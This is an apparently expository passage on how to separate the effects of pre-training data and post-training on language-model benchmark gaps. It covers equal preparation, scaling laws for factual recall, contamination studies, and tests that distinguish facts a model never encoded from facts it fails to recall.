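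After all the models received the same fine-tuning, the regression explained 98.9% of the variance in MMLU scores. The typical error was therefore about a tenth of the standard deviation of the scores (√(1 − 0.989) ≈ 0.105), or 1.6 points if that standard deviation were 15 points. Computation explains most of the variation across a very wide range of models, but the data could still account for a gap of two or three points between two models of the same size.

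### Preparing every model in the same way

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same fine-tuning for the test task before any comparison, because training on the test task is hard to detect and probably impossible to forbid. This can change the rankings considerably. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places, and one moved by 21.

Equal preparation gives different models the same final stage of training, which comes close to filling one column of the four-cell table, but it does not erase what they learned in earlier stages. If a gap disappears, its cause was something that a modest amount of fine-tuning can supply. One model could still have learned it in pre-training, while the other's post-training lacked it. A gap that survives is more likely to reflect stored facts or a skill that takes longer to learn.

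Yang and colleagues gave three chat models the same reinforcement learning on factual questions, as described earlier, so their results roughly show how equal preparation affects gaps in recall. The gap between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B narrowed from 14.1 points to 9.9 on TriviaQA but widened from 8.8 to 12.3 on Natural Questions. Equal preparation therefore did not remove the difference in recall, although it had removed the difference on MMLU. The remaining gaps fit the view that the two models store different numbers of facts, but the models also differ slightly in size and had different post-training beforehand.

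### Preparation by reinforcement learning

The results of supervised preparation depend on the training examples. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Two analysts who used different training data could therefore reach different conclusions, even if each prepared all their models in the same way.

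Their alternative needs only one solved example. In the first stage, reinforcement learning on that example teaches the model the expected format. The second stage uses the benchmark questions without their answers. The model writes 32 responses to each question, and training rewards those that give the most common answer. Changing the solved example moved the MATH500 score by less than a point. The method also raised the correlation between model rankings on two mathematics tests from 0.58 to 0.91.

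A model trained on the test questions could adapt to them. To check this, Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH500 and tested on both halves, and the scores were nearly the same. The method is also faster than the supervised version. In their example with a small model, supervised preparation and testing took 32 times as long as testing alone, and the new method took 6.6 times as long.

They then applied the method to mathematics models that share a base model and differ only in later training. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat their base by an average of 27 points, but the gap almost disappeared after preparation. For a model built on Llama 3.2 3B, the MATH500 scores before preparation were 0.6 for the base and 50.0 for the fine-tuned version. After preparation, they were 40.5 and 46.3. Models that had learned from the reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1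 kept a lead, so some post-training adds more than familiarity with the task.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are artifacts of task familiarity. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a few hundred steps of similar training can reproduce most of those gains. Preparation is a form of reinforcement learning on mathematics, which may have taught the base model some reasoning. The original scores also came from other teams' tests, so different test settings may explain part of the change.

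Majority voting works only when separate answers can match and the model is often right. On a clinical diagnosis test, one model trained without the solved example answered "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. On trivia questions, voting could reinforce a popular wrong answer. Voting cannot work for AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post, because no two responses will be the same.

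### Base and post-trained models at equal computation

Another way to separate the stages is to compare base models with the best chat models built on a similar amount of pre-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones. For each test, they estimated a boundary that only 2% of post-trained models exceed at a given level of computation:

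q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz)),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training computation. The boundary rises from y₀ towards y₀ + L as computation grows, and a and b set where the rise occurs and how steep it is. The scores below are for 10²⁴ operations, roughly the pre-training computation of the larger DeepSeek-V2 model.

| Test | Boundary score | Gain from post-training |
|---|---|---|
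| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 82.8% | Large |
| MATH, hardest level | 53.9% | Large |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70.0% | Small |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Small |
| MuSR | 53.5% | Small |
| GPQA | 42.4% | Small |

Base models already lie close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it on IFEval and MATH. This partly supports the rule of thumb, since post-training greatly improved instruction following but only slightly raised scores on a test of academic knowledge. But post-training also produced large gains in mathematics, which is not a matter of style. The boundary for mathematics kept rising over time, while the boundaries for the four tests with small gains stayed fairly stable.

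The effect of model size also differs between mathematics and knowledge tests. In the latest period, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters was 94% on MATH but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. Better training has brought small models close to the maximum in mathematics, but larger models still do better on the knowledge test.

However, the boundary describes the best 2% of models, so it shows how much post-training can raise scores but not how much it can lower them. Two chat models with equally good bases could still differ on MMLU-Pro because post-training harmed one of them. The small gain on MMLU-Pro is also ambiguous, because the pre-training data of many base models included multiple-choice practice, which had already taught them part of what post-training could have. None of the six tests measures open-ended recall of facts or uses a judge.

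*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reached a compatible result with a different method. It fitted a statistical model to data from 285 language models in 170 families, treating the chat versions of a model as a separate family from its base versions. It modeled each skill as the sum of a hidden family effect and the effects of model size and training tokens. The chat versions of Yi-1.5 were clearly better than the base versions at following instructions but differed very little in other skills.

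### A law for factual recall

These comparisons use computation, which combines parameters and tokens, and they give little information about which facts a model can recall. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) studied recall more directly in *Predictable Confabulations* by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. An automated service checked whether each reference was real and its details correct, and a language model judged its relevance. They multiplied the two scores to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

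For the 16 models that use all their parameters for every token, Smith and colleagues fitted

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

P is the number of parameters in billions and S the number of scholarly works on the topic in the OpenAlex database. They used S as a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training data, which they could not inspect. The formula gives the following values for a common topic and a rare one:

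| Parameters | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | Rural school dropout (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

According to the fit, having ten times as many works on a topic improves recall about as much as doubling the model's size, because 10^(0.46/1.48) is about 2. The trend with size also held when Smith and colleagues added mixture-of-experts models and counted all their parameters. This supports matching models on total parameters when comparing recall.

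The law, like the exposure curve from the Wikipedia experiments, suggests that the missing text had a small effect in the larger DeepSeek pair. If each fact appeared 26% less often, the formula predicts that the chat model's TriviaQA score would fall by only about 0.7 points, while the actual gap is 4.4 points. Neither estimate is precise. Extra works on a topic often add new facts instead of repeating old ones, so recall could depend more steeply on how often each fact appears in the training data than on S. References are also only one kind of fact.

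Model size alone explained 42% of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic, and topic frequency explained another 18%. Smith and colleagues attribute the remaining 40% to other factors, and note that models of the same size but with different training differed by up to 0.23 in quality. In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 405B and its Hermes version share their pre-training, so later training must explain any real difference between them. In another, Llama 8B and Qwen3 8B differ in both pre-training and later training.

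We can't attribute the whole 40% to training data or alignment. Each combination rests on at most ten references. If these were independent and each simply right or wrong, chance alone would give a standard deviation of √(0.25/10), or 0.16, at a quality of 0.5. In the middle of the range, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.18, so chance could account for up to three quarters of the unexplained variance there. Smith and colleagues argue against measurement noise because a simpler score, based only on whether the title was real, gave almost the same fit, but both scores use the same references and so share that source of chance. The crude measure of topic frequency must also contribute to the unexplained variance.

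Averaging over topics removes much of this noise. Parameter count then explains 79% of the variance between the 16 models. The remaining 21% better indicates how much other features of pre-training and post-training could matter together. Llama models tended to score above the common trend and Gemma and Qwen models below it, but the study cannot show whether pre-training or post-training caused this.

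### One general dimension of benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a developer who attributes a TriviaQA gap to web text may be wrong to assume that the score reflects something specific to knowledge. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* measures this correlation between benchmarks with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then repeats the search on the remaining variation.

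The first component explained about half of the variance, and every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight. Epoch AI interprets it as general capability. The second component, which was only borderline significant, separated models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models filled the top five places. The remaining components were no larger than those in random data.

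If half of the variation belongs to a general dimension and most of the rest looks like noise, explanations specific to one benchmark can account for little of it. Such explanations are still possible, because the heavily weighted benchmarks cover science, mathematics, code and puzzles, and include no test of recalled facts like TriviaQA or judged test like AlpacaEval. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike. A general dimension alone cannot explain the DeepSeek pairs, because the coder models scored lower on TriviaQA and higher on Arena-Hard.

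The number of dimensions also depends on the method. In a master's thesis at Oxford, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. A standard analysis found one factor that explained 72% of the shared variance, which Kearns argues partly stands in for model size. A new statistical model that included size and used a curved relation between ability and score found two large factors, with 41% and 36%. But using the curved relation without size produced almost the same split (41% and 37%), so the curve probably mattered more than the correction for size. Cai and colleagues settled on four skills for their own collection of tests.

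Epoch AI suggests that the general dimension could reflect either a single underlying ability that raises all scores or separate abilities that developers work on all at once. The scores would look much the same in both cases. If developers do improve the abilities together, the general dimension partly reflects that practice, which also makes it hard to separate the contributions of web text and alignment.

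### Contamination that returns after post-training

Some gaps come from contamination, meaning that the test questions themselves were in the training data. Test-task training can occur without such a leak. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found signs of it on GPQA, which restricts access to its questions, and on MuSR, which was too new for much leakage. Contamination can still affect individual models. Zhang and colleagues mention a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B that scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model on the same base scored 36%. They did not investigate the cause, but such cases were part of the reason they estimated a boundary instead of taking the highest score.

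Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) found in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* that developers can't always rule out contamination by checking their base models. They continued the pre-training of two versions each of four small Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens. For one version, they inserted five copies of the GSM8K test questions and of MBPP, a programming test, into the first 2 billion tokens, and for the other they left them out. They then gave both versions the same post-training on clean data, either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

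The contaminated models' scores jumped when the test questions appeared in pre-training, but the advantage had almost disappeared by the end of that stage. Post-training restored it, and the contaminated version then led by more than 2 points in nearly every case, and by as much as 4 points for the smallest model. The gap came from an interaction between the two stages, but an analyst who saw equal base scores and unequal chat scores would probably attribute it to post-training, even though post-training was the same for both versions.

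After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models led only on the contaminated tests. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on similar tests whose questions had not leaked, so they may have learned something useful from the extra problems. The experiment is small, with models of up to 4 billion parameters, and its margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

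Kocyigit and Yildirim did not test factual questions, where contamination is especially hard to separate from the effect of more web text. A large web corpus may contain the same trivia websites that supplied TriviaQA's questions. A model trained on more web text could score higher because its training data included more of the questions or because it learned more about the world, and a developer could describe both causes as "more web data".

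### When good data and good alignment go together

None of these studies measured the amount of web text in each model's training or the quality of its alignment, because few developers publish either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the date of training as a proxy for training on the test task, and Smith and colleagues used a database of publications. Their results depend on how good these proxies are.

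Publishing the data mixtures would help, but developers with better data may also have better post-training. Suppose that one standard deviation of data quality adds 1 point to a score and one standard deviation of post-training quality adds 4. If an analyst can measure only data quality, the regression gives

estimated effect of data = 1 + 4ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of quality across models. With ρ at 0.8, the estimate is 4.2 points instead of 1. Testing more models of the same kind would make this wrong answer more precise. Measuring both qualities would remove the bias, but at that correlation the standard error would be about 1.7 times as large as if the two were unrelated.

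The results of Cai and colleagues suggest that ρ may be substantial, though its true value is unknown. After accounting for model size and tokens, they found a correlation of more than 0.5 between the family effects for instruction following and common-sense reasoning. Instruction following depends heavily on post-training, while common-sense reasoning rises strongly with model size. Skilled developers may do well at both pre-training and post-training, although post-training could also affect both skills directly.

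Comparing models that share a base partly avoids this problem. The leaderboard data used by Zhang and colleagues include more than 600 models built on Llama 3 8B. Since these models have the same pre-training, comparing their scores can show the effect of later training. Isolating the effect of pre-training data would require applying one post-training recipe to many bases that differ mainly in their web text. Even the ten bases used by Harada and colleagues did not allow this comparison.

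## Tests on a finished model: missing facts and facts it fails to recall

Smith and colleagues found that recall rises with a model's size and with how much people have written on a topic, but this relationship does not show whether a model that gets a fact wrong lacks it or stores it but fails to produce it. Anyone who can query a finished model can investigate this by testing the same fact in several ways. If the model is wrong every time, the fact is probably missing, which is an encoding failure. If it is right in one context and wrong in another, it probably stores the fact but cannot always produce it, which is a recall failure.

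### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built the WikiProfile benchmark for this purpose. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions on each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

Two of the ten questions test whether a model has encoded the fact. In one, the model is given the article up to just before Paterson's name and has to continue the text, much as it did in pre-training. The other uses the same text but ends with a question about the bassist's name. The team added this version because a chat model, trained to answer questions, may continue an article in some other plausible way.

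Four more questions test the model's knowledge without giving it the article. Two ask for the bassist, in different words, and two ask for the band. The team calls the band questions "reverse questions" because the article names the band before the bassist. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times, and a judge model marked the answers. The grade for a question q is

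g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

which leaves out partly correct answers and refusals. A model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four knowledge questions. The team ran the knowledge questions with and without thinking, which here means reasoning that the model writes before it answers. It ran the encoding questions only without thinking, so that a model could not work out a fact it had never stored.

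The results place each fact in one of five profiles. The table illustrates the profiles with another fact, that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester.

| Profile | Encoded | Known | What the model does with the Oasis fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | Cannot name the club even after reading the start of the article |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | Completes the article but fails at least one question about the gig, even with thinking |
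| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | Answers all the questions at once |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | Answers after going over the band's early days in Manchester |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | Works out the club from other facts, such as that new Manchester bands often played there |

### Encoded facts that the models could not recall

The team tested 13 models. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for three of the stronger ones.

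| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%, so very few of their errors came from missing facts. Without thinking, Gemini failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%.

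Thinking recovered 58% of these unrecalled facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 64% for GPT-5. Across all the models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of them, but less than 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. Thinking also made these models more consistent. More varied guesses, an explanation that Calderon and colleagues considered, would raise the chance of at least one correct answer in eight but would not make a model reliably correct. Since each question concerns a single fact, the team concludes that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored.

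Recall failures were most common for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions followed the article's order, but 74% when they reversed it. Thinking reduced that difference from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for most models, so those models could recognise answers that they failed to produce.

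The definitions exaggerate the contrast between encoding and recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four others. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, independently of the others. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know only 0.9⁴ = 66%, even though every test was equally hard. Real results are not independent, but the strict standard still lowers GPT-5's score considerably. GPT-5 knew 65% of its encoded facts when it had to answer in both directions, compared with 83% and 74% for each direction alone. TriviaQA tests each fact with a single question, so recall failures should lower GPT-5's score there by less than the headline figure suggests.

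### Smaller models lack more facts

Google's open Gemma 3 models showed a different pattern. The last column of the table is the share of encoded facts that each model recalled directly.

| Model | Encoding failure | Encoded but not known without thinking | Direct recall | Direct recall, as a share of encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.5% | 0.9% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 32.5% | 10.4% | 24% |
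| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 23.6% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 40.2% | 36.2% | 47% |

Most unknown facts were missing altogether in the two smaller models, as were over a third in the 27B model. DeepSeek's smaller coder and chat models fall within the Gemma 3 size range, so these results probably apply to them better than GPT-5's do. Missing facts could explain much of their TriviaQA gap.

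The larger models encoded far more facts than the smaller ones, and they directly recalled a larger share of the facts they had encoded. Both storage and access therefore improved with size, even though recall failures did not become rarer as a share of all facts. Calderon and colleagues write instead that greater size increases what these models store without necessarily improving what they can access.

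Prompting the Gemma models to reason helped much less than thinking helped GPT-5. For the 27B model, it recovered 21% of the encoded but unknown facts. It also made the models less consistent. They were more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts, but reliably correct answers became rarer. The benefit of thinking may therefore depend on post-training that teaches a model to use it, although the Gemma and GPT models differ in many other ways.

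### Splitting a gap into encoding and recall

These figures make it possible to split a gap between two finished models. If a model encodes a share E of the facts and directly recalls a share R of those, it directly recalls E × R of all the facts. The gap between models A and B is then

(E_A − E_B) × (R_A + R_B)/2 + (R_A − R_B) × (E_A + E_B)/2.

The first term is the part that comes from encoding, and the second is the part that comes from recall. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5 by 10.6 points on direct recall, of which 1.9 come from encoding and 8.7 from recall. Also counting the facts that each model recalls only with thinking reduces the lead to 4.0 points. Gemma 3 27B leads Gemma 3 12B by 12.6 points, of which 5.3 come from encoding and 7.3 from recall.

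This is a Shapley split, like the one used earlier for training stages, but it attributes shares of the gap to two kinds of failure. It does not show which stage caused either kind.

### Supplying the first token of the answer

A simpler test gives the model the first token of the correct answer as a hint and lets it write the rest. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked 16 open chat models questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and a similar collection, WebQuestions, first without the hint and then with it. Their main results exclude single-token answers, where the hint would have been the whole answer.

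Starting the answer with the right token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The share was 40% to 50% for 13 of the models and lower for the three least accurate ones. Starting with a random token made every model less accurate, so the benefit came from the token being correct.

A hint carries information, so a model with no stored facts about the 1900 Olympics might still produce Paris from the letter P. To test for this, Sok and colleagues took questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely ones. They paired questions whose answers were of the same type, such as a place or a person, and whose first tokens had about the same probability under the model. They then ran each question with its own first token and with its partner's. If the hint only narrowed the options, the models' confidence should have been equal after either token. In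 the four models tested, confidence was higher after the correct token for 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% by chance.

That is a modest difference. If a model recognised the correct start for some questions and was at chance on the rest, it recognised the start for only 20% to 33% of all the questions. Many of the corrected errors on these questions may be due more to the hint than to a stored fact.

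Other evidence suggests that models could reach many of the corrected answers without a hint. Llama 3.1 8B tried each question 16 times, with reasoning. It got at least one correct answer on 77% of the questions that the hint had fixed, compared with 59% of all the questions it had originally missed. Some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses.

The test can also help compare two models, because a hint should narrow a gap that comes from trouble starting an answer. On the English questions in MKQA, a multilingual collection, Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.9% and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 29.3%. With the hint, they scored 61.7% and 52.4%, so Llama's lead grew slightly, from 8.6 points to 9.3. This is consistent with Llama having stored more of the facts. However, the two models divide text into tokens differently, so their hints and question sets differed slightly.

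### From a type of failure to a stage of training

Calderon and colleagues suggest that encoding failures call for changes to pre-training, such as a larger model or broader data, and that post-training could address recall failures. They add that different pre-training data might also improve recall. The stage where a gap can be fixed is therefore not necessarily the stage that caused it.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, produced recall failures through pre-training alone. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. When each person had only one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models learned to reproduce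 the text but could answer hardly any of the test questions. A larger model, longer pre-training and different fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem.

Such a model would pass a test of encoding but fail a test of knowledge, and the type of post-training used in the experiments could not fix this. Including several biographies of each person in the pre-training data, with varied wording and order, did help. Mixing the questions about half of the people into pre-training also helped, raising accuracy on the other half to 86.6% even when each person had only one biography.

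Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for the cause inside the models. Models trained on varied biographies of each person linked each fact closely to the person's name, so a question containing the name was enough to retrieve it. Models trained on a single biography of each person tied the facts to the surrounding words, which a question does not repeat.

Wording also matters when a model learns new facts through fine-tuning. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), a Llama model's accuracy on questions about companies rose with the number of paraphrases of each fact and began to level off at about three.

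These findings suggest another way web text could affect TriviaQA scores. A larger web corpus may add few new facts but word each one in more ways, which would make the facts easier to recall. Zhu and colleagues could therefore be right to attribute the coder model's deficit to web data even if the model had encoded every fact. The same mechanism could explain why Gemini 3 Pro encoded most rare facts but often failed to recall them, since rare facts tend to appear in fewer wordings. The trouble with reverse questions may likewise come from the order in which pre-training text usually mentions two names.

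Attributing encoding failures to pre-training is safer but can still be wrong. Two models may have trained on the same text and differ only in how much they can store. The encoding test can also mistake an effect of post-training for a missing fact, because post-training makes models worse at continuing ordinary text. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) measured this effect on about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and other sources. The typical probability given to the correct next word fell from 10.1% for the base Llama 2 7B to 7.2% for its chat version, and from 10.2% to 7.8% for OLMo 2 7B after preference training. Both drops were larger than the gain from moving to a 13B base model.

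A chat model could therefore fail to complete an article that its base model would complete correctly. Asking a direct question after the same text reduces this risk, but the surest check is to run the encoding test on the base model as well.

### Inside base and post-trained versions

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look for changes that its answers do not reveal. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions while the models judged whether statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" were true. They ran each model on a true statement and on a false one that differed only in the city. They then reran the false statement, replacing the internal activity for one token at one layer at a time with the activity from the true statement. Where the replacement moved the answer towards "TRUE",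 that part of the network was contributing information about the fact.

The resulting maps for the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. Copying activity from a base model into its post-trained version almost always had the expected effect, while copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training seems to have kept the base model's representations usable and added new ones. But the maps show where a model processes facts, so two models with the same map could still differ in how many facts they store.

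Laubrock (2026) examined whether models use the information they represent in *Represented but misread*. He trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity, and compared them with the model's own true-or-false answers. Some statements were negated, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," and the others were ordinary statements about varied facts. The table shows how often the probe or the model's answer ranked a true statement above a false one. The percentages are converted from the published sensitivity scores, and chance is 50%.

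| Statements | Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | OLMo 2 7B | About 100% | 71% | 99% |
| Negated | Apertus 1.5 8B | About 100% | 27% | About 100% |
| Negated | OLMo 3 7B Think | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Varied facts | OLMo 2 7B | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| Varied facts | Apertus 1.5 8B | 92% | 84% | 88% |
| Varied facts | OLMo 3 7B Think | 91% | 87% | 83% |

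The probes separated true negated statements from false ones in every base model, but the Apertus base model ranked them in the wrong order nearly three times in four. Supervised fine-tuning corrected this. On the varied facts, the answers were already close to the probes in accuracy, and post-training changed them much less. Laubrock concludes that post-training improved answers when the model represented more than its answers showed, but did little when the model lacked the knowledge.

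To find out where the correction occurred, he copied activity from fine-tuned models into their base models. Copying it halfway through the network, at only the few tokens after the statement, was enough to correct the base models' answers. This suggests that fine-tuning had changed how the models turned the information into an answer. In OLMo 2, copying the activity at the statement, a few layers earlier, transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had also altered how the model represented a negated statement. In three other models, the most this test transferred was between 19% and 45%.

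In a further experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a German news text. The model became almost perfect at judging new news texts when the training labels were correct, but stayed close to chance when they were random. Probes could still detect authorship about equally well after either kind of training. Training on the correct news labels also made the model worse than chance on short chat messages, where the signs of AI writing were different.

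A small amount of post-training can therefore determine whether a model uses information it already has, and can make its answers better or worse. This makes it more plausible that DeepSeek's post-training on code and mathematics affected the coder models' factual answers. The evidence is indirect, however, because the prompt in the authorship task contains all the relevant information, and judging a statement is easier than recalling a name.

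### What each explanation predicts

Suppose chat model A beats chat model B, which is the same size, by several points on TriviaQA. B may lack some of the facts, its pre-training may have left them hard to recall, or its post-training may keep it from stating them. These explanations predict different results when testers vary the questions. An outsider can afford to run most of the comparisons, since profiling a leading model on WikiProfile costs about $500.

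A larger gap on rare facts could come from either missing facts or poor recall, so testers should also check whether the models can complete the original passages. Multiple-choice tests are informative only if both models have had similar practice with the format. Letting the models think before answering is a fair test only if both have been trained to do so, as the Gemma results show. Repeated sampling can reveal answers that a model rarely gives on its first try, as Yang and colleagues found, but it also gives the model more chances to guess correctly.

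Only comparing the base and chat versions can separate the two explanations that involve poor recall. Testers should give the base models solved examples. Even then, a gap that appears only after post-training could come from an interaction between pre-training and post-training.

| Comparison | B lacks the facts | B's pre-training left the facts hard to recall | B's post-training keeps it from stating the facts |
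|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the original passage | B trails A | Little or no gap | Little or no gap between the base models |
| Rare or common facts | Larger gap on rare facts, including in passage completion | Larger gap on rare facts and reverse questions, but not in passage completion | Gap on common facts as well |
| Multiple choice or free answer | B trails in both | Gap narrows with multiple choice | Gap narrows with multiple choice |
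| Thinking on or off | Most of the gap remains with thinking | Gap narrows with thinking | Gap narrows, unless the cause is answer format or refusals |
| Many samples or one | Most of the gap remains with many samples | Gap narrows with many samples | Gap narrows, unless B nearly always refuses or uses the wrong format |
| Base or chat version | Gap already exists between the base models | Gap already exists between the base models | Gap appears or grows after post-training |
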